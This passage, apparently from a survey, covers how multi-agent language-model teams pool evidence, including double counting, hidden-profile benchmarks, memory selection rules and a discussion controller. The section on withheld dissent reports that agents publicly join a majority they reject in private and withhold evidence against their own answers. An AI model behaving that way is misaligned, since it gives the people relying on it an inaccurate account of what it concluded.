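Chu and Shen call this corrected Bayesian pooling. It gives the right answer if the agents' private evidence is conditionally independent given Y and S. Here, once we know whether the switch is faulty and what the shared evidence is, one sensor's reading must give no further information about the other's. Two sensors next to the same blocked fan would break this condition, because the fan could make both wrong at once.

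The reader can't tell from the reports whether the condition holds. Two reports of 0.90 can justify quite different conclusions.

| What the two agents have | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| The same shared evidence and the same sensor reading | 0.90 |
| Shared evidence that gives 0.8, and independent sensors | 0.956 |
| Entirely separate evidence, starting from 0.5 | 0.989 |

Averaging the log-odds is correct in the top row, and adding them is correct in the bottom row. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) similarly concludes that the choice between these two methods depends on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports can, in general, distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. Bara also had a language model produce between 1 and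 32 reports from a single source. A rule that treated these reports as independent became overconfident as their number grew. Its stated ranges contained the true value in 94 per cent of cases with one report, but in only 26 per cent with 32.

Even with independent evidence, the reader needs to know the probability that the shared evidence supports. Chu and Shen obtained it by asking a model for a separate forecast based only on the shared evidence. When nobody knows that probability, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) suggests giving each report less than its full weight, which reduces the double counting without removing it. More simply, each agent can report its probability before and after seeing its private evidence. Dietrich proved in *Bayesian group belief* (2010) that these two numbers are enough when the agents' information is independent, so they needn't describe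 the evidence.

Combining reports with the wrong formula can lose information without the error being obvious. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) simulates two sources that have independent evidence and start from a probability of 0.3. Correct pooling gained 0.358 bits of information per question, and counting the starting probability twice lost 0.056 bits, almost a sixth of that gain. Yet wrong formulas often lead to the right yes-or-no answer. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63, so a team that acts on anything above 0.5 would act either way. Counting correct answers may therefore not reveal that a team is combining its reports badly.

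### Evidence that partly overlaps

Agents' evidence often partly overlaps. In the outage, heat can slow a switch and cause it to lose traffic, so the hot switch and the traffic loss are partly the same evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models can account for such overlap. In its yes-or-no puzzles, two sources issued three reports each. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, but reports from the same source could share that source's errors.

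Suppose three reports from one source all favour yes, and the starting probability of yes is 0.5. The correct probability after the reports is 0.86 if their errors are independent, 0.74 if the correlation between the errors is 0.3, and 0.65 if the reports are copies. The popular advice to count each source once gives 0.65 in all three cases, so it is correct only for copies.

The models received a full description of how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined the reports almost perfectly without further advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The first two models could reason briefly before answering and the other two had reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the difference.

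Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and this raised their mean squared error by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. A developer therefore can't fix double counting with one general instruction, and in a real team perhaps nobody knows how strongly the reports depend on each other.

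Agents can make the overlap easier to calculate by naming the evidence they used. Tammet and colleagues consider three arguments for the same conclusion, each with three steps that are 85 per cent likely to be valid. The first argument shares one step with the second, and the second shares a different step with the third. A program that has the list of steps can calculate that at least one argument holds with probability 0.898. If it instead merges the first two arguments into a single number before adding the third, it gets 0.832, because the merged number no longer shows which steps it depends on. An agent that merges two other agents' reports before passing them on causes the same problem.

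### Tests with known answers

Chu and Shen tested their framework on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the exact probability. Their agents ran on three small open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B.

The first task, monitoring, resembles the switch example. Three agents see the same inspection result, and each has a private reading from a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. The readings are conditionally independent, so the reporting loss is zero. As predicted, corrected pooling gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models. When the shared inspection was right 75 per cent of the time, the average loss was 0.398 nats with corrected pooling and 0.638 with uncorrected pooling, which counts the inspection three times. Always answering 50 per cent would give a loss of 0.693, so the overcounting removed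 about four fifths of the benefit of the evidence.

The probability reports also used more tokens than the three sensor readings, about 34 compared with 24, and required four forecasts instead of one.

The compatibility task extends the connector example. One agent knows the connector type, capacity and temperature rating that an order requires, and the other knows what the product offers. Chu and Shen set aside four of the 64 possible combinations for development and tested the other 60. A model that received the specifications judged all 60 correctly, but corrected pooling of the agents' probabilities got only 44 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format of the reports.

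Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so answering "incompatible" every time would do about as well as the score of 44. The reports did carry some information, since their loss of 0.479 nats is below the roughly 0.59 a reader would get by always giving the overall rate of compatible products. But that information wasn't enough to improve the yes-or-no answers.

These results show that reporting probabilities can be harmless or harmful, but not whether the formula predicts the amount of harm. To test this, Chu and Shen designed a task with an adjustable reporting loss. Two agents each have a sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code. Whether the digits are equal is a clue to the machine's state, but neither digit is informative alone, so each agent's probability reflects only its sensor reading. Chu and Shen controlled how much information the reports omitted by making the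 code clue more or less reliable. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B with sensors that are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the code clue is wrong | Predicted loss from reporting probabilities | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 |

The prediction was off by at most 0.020 nats in all nine settings tested. This is good evidence that the larger model's poor results with probability reports came from the missing information, not weak reasoning.

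Sending all the facts helps only if the receiver can use them. The smaller Qwen model gave 19 invalid answers in 288 attempts to use the complete evidence, and Chu and Shen penalised these heavily. With the penalties included, the model did better in six of the nine settings when a fixed formula combined its incomplete reports than when it used the complete evidence.

### Asking first, and reading what arrives

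In the compatibility task, each agent could tell which specifications mattered, but the outage team's hardware agent often can't tell which of its readings matter. Chu and Shen study this problem with a lookup task. One agent has a manual that states, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needs servicing. Another agent knows which code has appeared. Messages could total at most 64 tokens.

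If the manual holder spoke first, it had to guess what to send. A fixed rule sent the first seven rows, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The final answer was correct in 74 cases, so at least 45 correct answers were guesses. When the other agent first asked for the code it needed, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. Asking first gave no advantage when everyone knew the code from the start, because the manual holder could then send the right row without being asked.

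Results from communication theory explain the gap. A single message that can answer any possible question about a manual needs a number of bits proportional to the manual's length. If the reader asks first, a 64-row manual requires only six bits for the question and one for the answer. Similarly, the software agent could ask whether any device between the checkout and the payments database ran hot before 14:05, and the hardware agent could answer in one line without guessing that temperature mattered.

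However, the agents have to include the query. Gemma omitted it in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got with the fixed rule. The final reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the query and the right row.

Compression can make asking unnecessary, at least for small tables. Chu and Shen also encoded the manual so that each character stood for four rows. The whole 64-row manual then fitted into the message, and Qwen3.5-27B read it without a mistake. With a 1,024-row table, the model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly even though the whole table arrived, and two of its three errors were confident. It got all 25 right when the researchers repeated the test with the same messages and eight times as much room for reasoning, so the earlier errors were failures of utilization.

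Asking first also gave 25 correct answers out of 25 and needed only 28 tokens of messages. But the models processed about eight times as many tokens in total as they did when reading the compressed table with the smaller reasoning allowance.

All of these tasks are synthetic, with two possible answers, numbered facts, and probabilities that the researchers specified in advance. An outage has none of these features. Filbry and colleagues found that capable models can often calculate such probabilities if they can reason and run code, but a real log doesn't record how often a hot switch causes timeouts, so a developer can't calculate the exact reporting loss for the outage team. Stronger models would probably make fewer of the reading errors that the small ones made, but the limit on what probability reports can convey would remain, because it doesn't depend on the model.

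### Sharing likelihoods instead of conclusions

Instead of relying on the reader to subtract the shared evidence, agents can prevent double counting by leaving it out of their reports. In the switch example, each agent would report only that its sensor reading is 2.33 times as likely if the switch is faulty as if it is not. The reader multiplies the shared odds by both of these likelihood ratios, 4 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 21.8, and again gets a probability of 0.956.

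Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, compared the two kinds of report in simulations of agents looking for an object on a network of locations. The agents were mathematical models, not language models. In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at one of two places and could not gather more evidence. They still became more and more confident, because each treated the other's belief as new evidence. Two agents that both start at 0.8 and multiply their odds by each other's at every exchange would reach 0.94 after one exchange and 0.996 after two.

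In another simulation, four agents began with a strong but false belief about where the object was. All of them eventually visited that location and didn't see the object, but reports from other agents outweighed what they observed. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared likelihoods instead of beliefs.

Still, across all starting positions, the agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as those that shared beliefs. A result in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) may help explain this. Simulated robots searched for valuable rocks and, at regular intervals, pooled what they had learned. When the robots began with an accurate assumption about the rocks, double counting distorted their beliefs but didn't reduce their rewards. When they all began with the same wrong assumption, removing the double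 counting raised the accuracy of their beliefs from 0.72 to 0.95 and increased their rewards. A team that double counts can therefore perform well until its members share a wrong assumption.

In Wu and colleagues' method, each robot sends only the evidence it has gathered since the last exchange, and the team adds this to a single shared belief. The method works even if some messages are late or lost, as long as each robot keeps track of which evidence it has already added. Agents with a shared memory could do the same. An agent that reads "faulty switch, 80 per cent" and then checks a sensor would record the sensor's reading and leave the 80 per cent unchanged. If it wrote "faulty switch, 90 per cent" as a new entry, a later agent might count the evidence behind the original 80 per cent twice.

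Likelihoods don't solve the connector problem if they cover only whether the connectors match. An order for type A is just as likely if the connectors match as if they don't, so both agents would report a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader would learn nothing. The agents need to answer a more detailed question. Çatal and colleagues' agents reported a likelihood for every location, not just for "the object is nearby". The three detectives could likewise have reported how well their evidence fitted each suspect and the possibility of no theft, and a reader could then have calculated the correct probability of 0.10.

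In general, the list of possibilities has to be detailed enough that the agents' pieces of evidence are independent given the true possibility. For the connectors, the list needs all four combinations of ordered and delivered types. An agent that has seen an order for type A would then report that two combinations are possible and two are not, which is equivalent to reporting "type A". When evidence depends on other evidence in complicated ways, a sufficient likelihood report may be no shorter than the evidence itself.

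### When a verdict-only report is enough

A reader can work out the joint answer from the agents' probabilities, without seeing the evidence behind them, if the agents' private evidence is conditionally independent, each agent states its probability accurately, and the reader knows what the shared evidence supports. Probabilities are also enough if one agent has all the relevant evidence and the reader knows which agent that is. A bare verdict such as "faulty switch" is less informative than a probability, because the agent's probability could be 0.51 or 0.99.

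The outage team doesn't meet these conditions. Its evidence about heat and traffic overlaps, and some of it makes sense only in combination. For instance, an agent needs both the 84 °C reading and the line in the manual about heat to work out that the switch has slowed down. The agents should therefore send these facts, not just their estimates of what caused the outage.

Agents may not be able to make up for a poor first report by continuing to talk. Rational people who take turns stating their probabilities will eventually come close to agreement, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the amount they have to say doesn't depend on how much they know. But they may agree on a poor answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example equivalent to the connectors, in which two experts agree on 50 per cent from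 the start and so never learn anything from each other.

They prove that agreement does lead to an accurate answer when the experts' pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two thermometers on the same switch are usually substitutes. The temperature and the line in the manual are complements, because each is worth more to someone who has the other. The proof requires the pieces to remain substitutes whatever the experts have already revealed. "Accurate" means close to what the experts would conclude from their pooled evidence, and that conclusion may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

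How much a report must contain also depends on what the team will do with it. If the shop replaces any switch that is more than 90 per cent likely to be faulty, it will replace switch 7 whether the reader calculates 95.6 or 98.9 per cent. But if a replacement would close the shop for a day and the owners require 97 per cent, double counting the shared evidence would lead them to close it when the correct figure is below their threshold.

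## Relevant facts that never reach the decision

The hardware agent had room to report the fact that mattered, because "Switch 7 is hot" is as short as "All devices are running". Chu and Shen would call leaving it out a failure of selection. Psychologists have studied the same failure in people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test called the hidden profile. In this test, the facts that all group members know favour a wrong answer, and facts that only one member knows reveal the right one.

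In a hidden profile, the members can find the right answer only by telling each other what they know, and people often don't. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Consilience*. People are more likely to mention and repeat a fact if several of them already know it, and a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups solve hidden profiles significantly less often than the same kind of problem when every member has all the facts.

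*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the test for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but not the driveway. Each leader also has one further fact.

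| Leader | Private fact | What it shows in combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With leader 2's fact, the bridge to West City is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | As above |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | With leader 4's fact, the way to East Town is blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | As above |

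The answer is North Hill, by the driveway. A private fact can rule out a town only when combined with its partner fact, so the two are complements, like the temperature of switch 7 and the manual's line about heat. Nobody tells the leaders that their information differs, so leader 4 has no particular reason to think the others don't know about the fire.

### How often groups of agents fail

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept 57 of these, which GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only their own.

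They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. In each run, several copies of one model voted, held a discussion and voted again. After the discussion, the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts from the start.

Most of the tasks have three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Before discussion, the models scored only 8 to 22 per cent, because the shared facts are misleading. Discussion raised their scores, on average, only to roughly the level of guessing. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67.1 per cent, while GPT-5-Nano didn't improve at all.

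Li and colleagues also recruited 24 groups of four people for three of the tasks. When given all the facts, people were right 60.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 agents 73.3 per cent. When the facts were split among the group, people were right 38.5 per cent of the time after a discussion and GPT-4.1 agents 23.3 per cent. So the people were worse than the agents at reasoning from complete information but better at pooling separate facts.

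Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 20.0 after ten, 23.3 after fifteen and 13.3 after twenty. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the final drop could be due to chance.

Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four was tested on only five tasks. Some decline is expected because larger groups have more private facts to share. If each agent holds one fact, the group needs all of them, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being mentioned, then three agents will mention every fact 51 per cent of the time and seven agents 21 per cent.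 The measured accuracy fell further, from 51 to 2 per cent.

These scores could mean that agents keep facts to themselves, or that they hear them and fail to use them. To find out which, the researchers made every agent put all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3 to 98.2, so the agents could use the facts well once they had them. Adding a secretary that summarised each round raised GPT-4.1 only to 24.1 per cent, because the secretary could summarise only what agents had already shared. Instructing agents to share everything took GPT-4.1 to only 46.7 per cent on the three tasks.

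A more structured discussion, called "exchange-then-decide", worked better. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 72.7 per cent, although the agents were not told that their information differed.

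Asking an agent for one or two facts may not work as well outside HiddenBench. An agent in that benchmark has about five facts, one of them private, so the request has a good chance of bringing out the private one. The hardware agent has thousands of readings and would have to rank a hot switch among the two most important.

### Newer models and realistic material

Most of those models date from 2025, and newer ones can do much better. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with eight rounds of discussion. Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.5. Also telling the agents to consider what the others might know or lack raised the scores to 75.3 and 79.2.

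But Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 38.4 per cent when its agents spoke in a fixed rotation, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1 per cent, although both models scored above 90 per cent when given all the facts. The 33-point gap between the two results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same benchmark probably comes mostly from how the researchers ran the discussion. A HiddenBench score therefore depends on the discussion format as well as the model.

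*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a game in which one copy of a model asks questions to identify a document and another copy answers them. Most losses came from one agent's mistakes, such as a wrong answer, rather than from a breakdown in communication. The questioner knows that its partner has information it needs, whereas agents in a hidden profile don't know this about each other, which may be why they fail to ask.

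HiddenBench also gives agents the facts, whereas real agents have to find them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that settles the answer only if none is missing. Across eight models, spreading those facts over a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 points compared with giving them all to one agent. Making the team find the facts in source documents lowered it by another 19.9 points. The outage team would fail in this second way if its hardware agent never noticed the temperature among its readings.

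Short messages caused losses too. On two sets of legal problems, increasing the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens raised GPT-5.5's score from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, and increasing it to 256 brought no further gain.

Questions can also be too narrow. In the finance problems, a coordinator that chose and questioned one agent at a time did worse than a fixed rotation in which agents addressed the whole problem. The gap was 17.8 points when each agent had one needed fact and 31.4 points when one agent had nearly all of them. In the second case, the agents with needed facts almost always got a turn, but the coordinator's question covered only part of what they had. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain invitation to contribute, the extra loss disappeared. Chu and Shen's agents did well by asking first because they knew which error code they needed. The writer in the outage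 team would need a broader question, such as whether anything unusual happened before 14:05.

### Agents that disagree only in private

Some agents withhold their disagreement as well as their facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied nine models on hidden profiles. In every round, they collected each agent's public answer and also asked it separately for a private one, telling it that nobody else would see it. Agents often joined a majority in public after rejecting its answer in private. The researchers don't claim that the private answer is the model's real belief, but a gap between the two answers still shows that the public vote hides some dissent.

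They describe the consequences with three rates. When an agent's private answer differs from the majority's, c is the chance that it states the majority's answer anyway. If it does, a is the chance that its private answer changes to match. Finally, γ is the net rate at which agents who see open disagreement move to the right answer. If nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

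1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if this is above 1, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for instance, c* is about 0.55, so a team can recover from a nearly unanimous mistake if its agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 per cent of the time, but not if they hide it more often.

In the experiments, the further a team was above its own threshold, the less discussion helped, both on the researchers' hidden profiles and on HiddenBench. The relation was unclear on one of the other two benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The formula tracks only answers, and it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, which happened when agents shared private clues in the discussion.

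Mansuri and colleagues also found that models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but mostly shared evidence for their own answer and withheld contrary evidence. The older GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often but used it less well. Teams almost never answered correctly without enough shared evidence, so a team's accuracy was roughly how often it shared enough evidence multiplied by how often it then answered correctly. A more capable reasoner can therefore make better use of shared evidence while making it less likely that the team shares enough.

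### What a short memory should keep

Even if the agents state everything, a developer may have to cut the discussion down to a short memory for the writer. The developer could keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, or the facts that are relevant to the decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each rule can fail badly.

On HiddenBench, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, keeping the rarest facts led to the right answer 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for an ordinary summary. But the rare facts in HiddenBench always help and the shared facts always mislead, so the benchmark can't show whether keeping the rarest facts works well in general.

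The researchers therefore built CrossProfile, a benchmark of 60 decisions with twelve facts each. Five facts support the right answer, three are decoys that favour a rival answer, and four are irrelevant. Each group is either known to all four agents or divided among them so that only one agent knows each fact. This gives eight versions of every decision, all containing the same sentences, for a total of 480 tasks.

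In one decision, a hospital buying a scanner is choosing between two suppliers, Ostrava and Hallum, and gives equal weight to price, electrical safety and repair times. Each favourable fact adds a point to a supplier's score and each unfavourable fact subtracts one. On all twelve facts, Ostrava scores 2 and Hallum scores 0, so Ostrava is the right choice.

Now suppose the memory keeps only four facts. Hallum passed every safety inspection, and its engineers reached 90 per cent of repair callouts within two hours. Ostrava failed a leakage test on one batch of scanners, but its price was about 8 per cent below the other bids. All four facts are relevant and true, so a check of each against the records would find nothing wrong. But Hallum now scores 2 and Ostrava 0, because the memory has dropped Hallum's nine-day wait for urgent repairs and its 11 per cent price rise, along with Ostrava's passed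 tests and quick engineers.

The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy when the memory had room for about 60 per cent of the material and the irrelevant facts were private. The last column gives its accuracy when the memory had no limit.

| Supporting facts | Decoys | Rarest first | Relevant first | First mentioned | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Shared | 97% | 74% | 26% | 54% |
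| Shared | Private | 22% | 67% | 96% | 91% |
| Private | Private | 69% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared | Shared | 58% | 69% | 66% | 75% |

The top row is the classic hidden profile, where keeping the rarest facts works because it drops the decoys. The same rule keeps the decoys in the second row, so it fails. On average across all eight versions, it did no better than choosing facts at random.

Selecting by relevance did better on average, at 72.6 per cent against 64.0, but in the classic case it scored 22 points below the rarest-first rule. A relevance filter lets decoys through because they are relevant. A hospital should want to know about Hallum's safety record, for example. Even with perfect labels, the filter scored 23 points below the rarest-first rule with Qwen and 31 points below it with Llama-3.1-8B.

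The reader's accuracy depended on how strongly the facts left in the memory favoured the right option. Qwen was right 13.5 per cent of the time when that option was two points behind, 76.0 per cent when it was two points ahead, and 96.2 per cent when it was at least four ahead. At a given balance, the rule that chose the facts made no detectable difference to accuracy.

A filter that kept only the supporting facts would need the answer in advance. Random selection preserves the balance of facts on average, but any single memory can still be unbalanced.

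### How names beside a fact sway the reader

In the top row of the table, the reader had all twelve facts and no limit on space but was right only 54 per cent of the time, even though the right option was two points ahead. This was largely due to the labels. Each line of the memory began with tags for the agents who had stated the fact, so a shared decoy had four tags and a private supporting fact had one.

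Removing the tags raised Qwen's accuracy in this case by 14.4 points and that of the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent. Assigning the same tags to facts at random, without changing the order of the lines, helped the two small models almost as much as removing them. The models had apparently treated a fact with four names beside it as better supported, an effect Imel and colleagues call social proof.

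This would make sense if four agents had observed the fact independently, but in CrossProfile the researchers gave it to all four. The outage team has the same problem. All four agents could report that engineers installed a release at 14:00, but they all read it on the same ticket. Only the hardware agent can report the hot switch. With four tags against one, the release would look better supported than the hot switch, even though each fact has a single source.

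The tags can also help. When the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were private, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. So a developer can't fix the problem just by deleting names, and doing so would also erase the record of where each claim came from. It would be safer to record how many separate observations support a fact than how many agents repeated it.

All this assumes that the agents stated their facts, which Imel and colleagues' script made them do. When the researchers let agents discuss HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds, no memory rule did detectably better than another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7 per cent of their private facts in full. That count misses paraphrases, but the model's accuracy also suggests that the agents shared few of their facts. The model answered correctly 25.6 per cent of the time after reading a full transcript,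 35.9 per cent with no notes, and 89.7 per cent with all the facts.

Asking the agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation raised Llama's accuracy by 25 points and made no detectable difference to Qwen's. No memory rule can recover a fact that no agent stated, so a developer should check what agents say before tuning what the memory keeps.

### A controller for the discussion

Babu and colleagues' controller, Consilience, is meant to bring out missing facts during the discussion. It doesn't answer the question itself. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer, and the controller calculates six numbers.

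| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty, H | How evenly the agents' average probabilities are spread over the answers |
| Disagreement, D | How far each agent's probabilities are from the average |
| Redundancy, R | How much the latest message repeats earlier ones |
| Evidence gain, G | Whether the latest message adds a new fact that bears on the decision |
| Cost, C | The length of the discussion in thousands of words |
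| Premature consensus, P | Early confidence without much new evidence |

P equals p(1 − G) when the average probability of the leading answer, p, is above 0.7, the evidence gain, G, is below 0.3 and the discussion is in its early rounds. Otherwise P is zero. If the outage team gave the release an average probability of 0.8 after an early message with an evidence gain of 0.1, P would be 0.72.

The controller combines the six into one score for the state of the discussion, with weights that the researchers set in advance:

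J = α₁H + α₂D + α₃R − α₄G + α₅C + α₆P

A lower J is better, so the controller chooses among four interventions to reduce it. It can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, ask for a fact nobody has shared, or invite a quiet agent to contribute. Some versions can also call a vote. The first two requests go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. With enough rounds, the hardware agent would probably be asked for something the others hadn't mentioned.

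Consilience comes with a statistical guarantee, which works as follows.

1. The controller proposes an intervention.
2. The system tries every available intervention from the same point in the discussion and calculates J after each. The proposal's regret is its J minus the lowest J.
3. The system compares this regret with a threshold from n earlier discussions. If α is the permitted failure rate, the threshold is the k-th smallest regret among them, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 39 discussions and α = 0.1, it is the 36th smallest.
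4. If the regret is above the threshold, the system uses the intervention with the lowest J instead.

If the new discussion is statistically like the earlier ones, the proposal's regret is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for each round separately, not for the whole discussion. Regret is defined by J, which has no term for truth, and Babu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the final answer is correct. A team could have an approved intervention in every round and still blame the release. An invented fact could even lower J if the system counted it as new evidence.

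The guarantee also seems to contribute little to the results. The system has to try every intervention to calculate the regret, which already shows which one gives the lowest J, so it could use that one directly. The simplest controller, a set of fixed rules, averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench with the approval step across the 12 models in the main test. Without that step, the researchers' figures for the same models average 82 per cent.

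The interventions themselves made a large difference, since agents speaking in a fixed rotation averaged only 26 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell most, on average, when quiet agents were no longer invited to speak, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents mostly fail by not mentioning what they know.

### When less information gives better answers

So far, the remedy has been to get more facts to the decision, but in some experiments, removing facts improved accuracy. When Imel and colleagues gave Qwen only the private facts from HiddenBench, it was right 91.3 per cent of the time, 21.5 percentage points more than with all the facts. With only the shared facts, it was right 5.6 per cent of the time. The improvement came from removing the shared facts, which are designed to mislead. CrossProfile shows what happens when the private facts mislead instead.

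Park and colleagues found a similar effect in tax problems where some agents had none of the needed facts. When those agents had source documents to read, they sent messages anyway, and the team of agents succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. Deleting their messages raised this to 68.9 per cent. When they had no documents, deleting their messages made no significant difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the length or the content of the messages did the harm. The researchers knew whose messages to delete because they had identified the needed facts beforehand, which a developer usually can't do.

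Consilience had no such advance knowledge, but on 11 of 12 models its rule-based controller beat agents that had all the facts. Its average lead across all 12 was 13 points, and most of the lead came from weaker models. Qwen3-4B scored 36.9 per cent with all the facts and 73.3 with the rule-based controller, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 95.4 and 100. Small models may use facts better when given them one at a time.

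The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with all the facts voted without discussion, so some of the benefit may come from several rounds of thinking. A fairer test would give every agent all the facts and then let the controller run the discussion.

These results support filtering when the reader handles long material badly or when someone knows which material is useless, but they don't support leaving out a fact merely because it is common, rare or off the expected topic.

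### Unjustified, or merely wrong?

Suppose the four village leaders agree on East Town. Their answer is wrong, but it may still be justified. Leader 3 knows the shared facts and that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. If the others have only repeated the shared facts, leader 3's evidence favours a wrong town, and an evidentialist could say that leader 3 is justified but mistaken.

But the members' facts together rule out both West City and East Town, so the group's belief is unjustified under Lackey's disclosure condition. It is also unjustified under Silva's account, and because every leader votes, nobody can object here that the facts belong to members who don't count. The belief could still be justified under Schmitt's account if the leaders accepted only the shared facts as their reasons.

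Li and colleagues designed HiddenBench so that the complete facts determine the answer. A wrong consensus on these tasks therefore always contradicts the group's pooled evidence. The benchmark has no tasks where the pooled evidence would mislead a group that followed it, as it would if an expired certificate that appeared in no record had caused the outage.

A reliabilist would face the generality problem again. This sort of discussion rarely led most of the 2025 models to the truth on hidden profiles, but it might do well where the shared facts support the right answer. None of these experiments measures how often real teams encounter hidden profiles.

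Right answers need the same scrutiny. In the classic version of CrossProfile, a reader with the rarest-first memory was right 97 per cent of the time, and the pooled evidence supported its answer. With the same rule, it was right only 22 per cent of the time when the decoys were the private facts. In both cases the reader sees a list of true, mostly single-source facts, and it can't tell from the list which case it is in.

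## Losses along a chain of agents, and what silence means

The agents in HiddenBench had complete facts but often failed to mention them. In a long chain of handoffs, an agent may have only part of a fact. For example, if switch 7 slows down whenever two particular jobs overlap, an agent that sees a single slowdown can't see the pattern, so it doesn't know which details to pass on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a chain loses this way.

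Liu's agents played 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules they had to discover. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has first made one further move. If the player takes too long, everything stops. An agent plays one life at a time and scores 0 to 5 marks, depending on how far it gets. Every life starts from a different layout, so the next player gains almost nothing from a memorised sequence of moves but always benefits from knowing a rule.

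The six models averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 marks without any information about a world, and at least 4.6 with a note from its designer that stated all the rules in at most 300 characters. So every model could use rules stated that briefly.

### Summaries of summaries

Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row.

| Arrangement | What each new life starts with | What the writer of a note can read |
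|---|---|---|
| Memory (M) | The same agent, with its whole history | No notes |
| Full record (F) | A new agent, with every earlier screen and action | No notes |
| Note from the record (C) | A new agent, with a 300-character note | The records of all lives so far |
| Note from the note (R) | A new agent, with a 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

The bottom row is the ordinary handoff. Each row differs from the one above it in a single respect, so the total loss, measured in marks over the last four lives, splits exactly into three parts:

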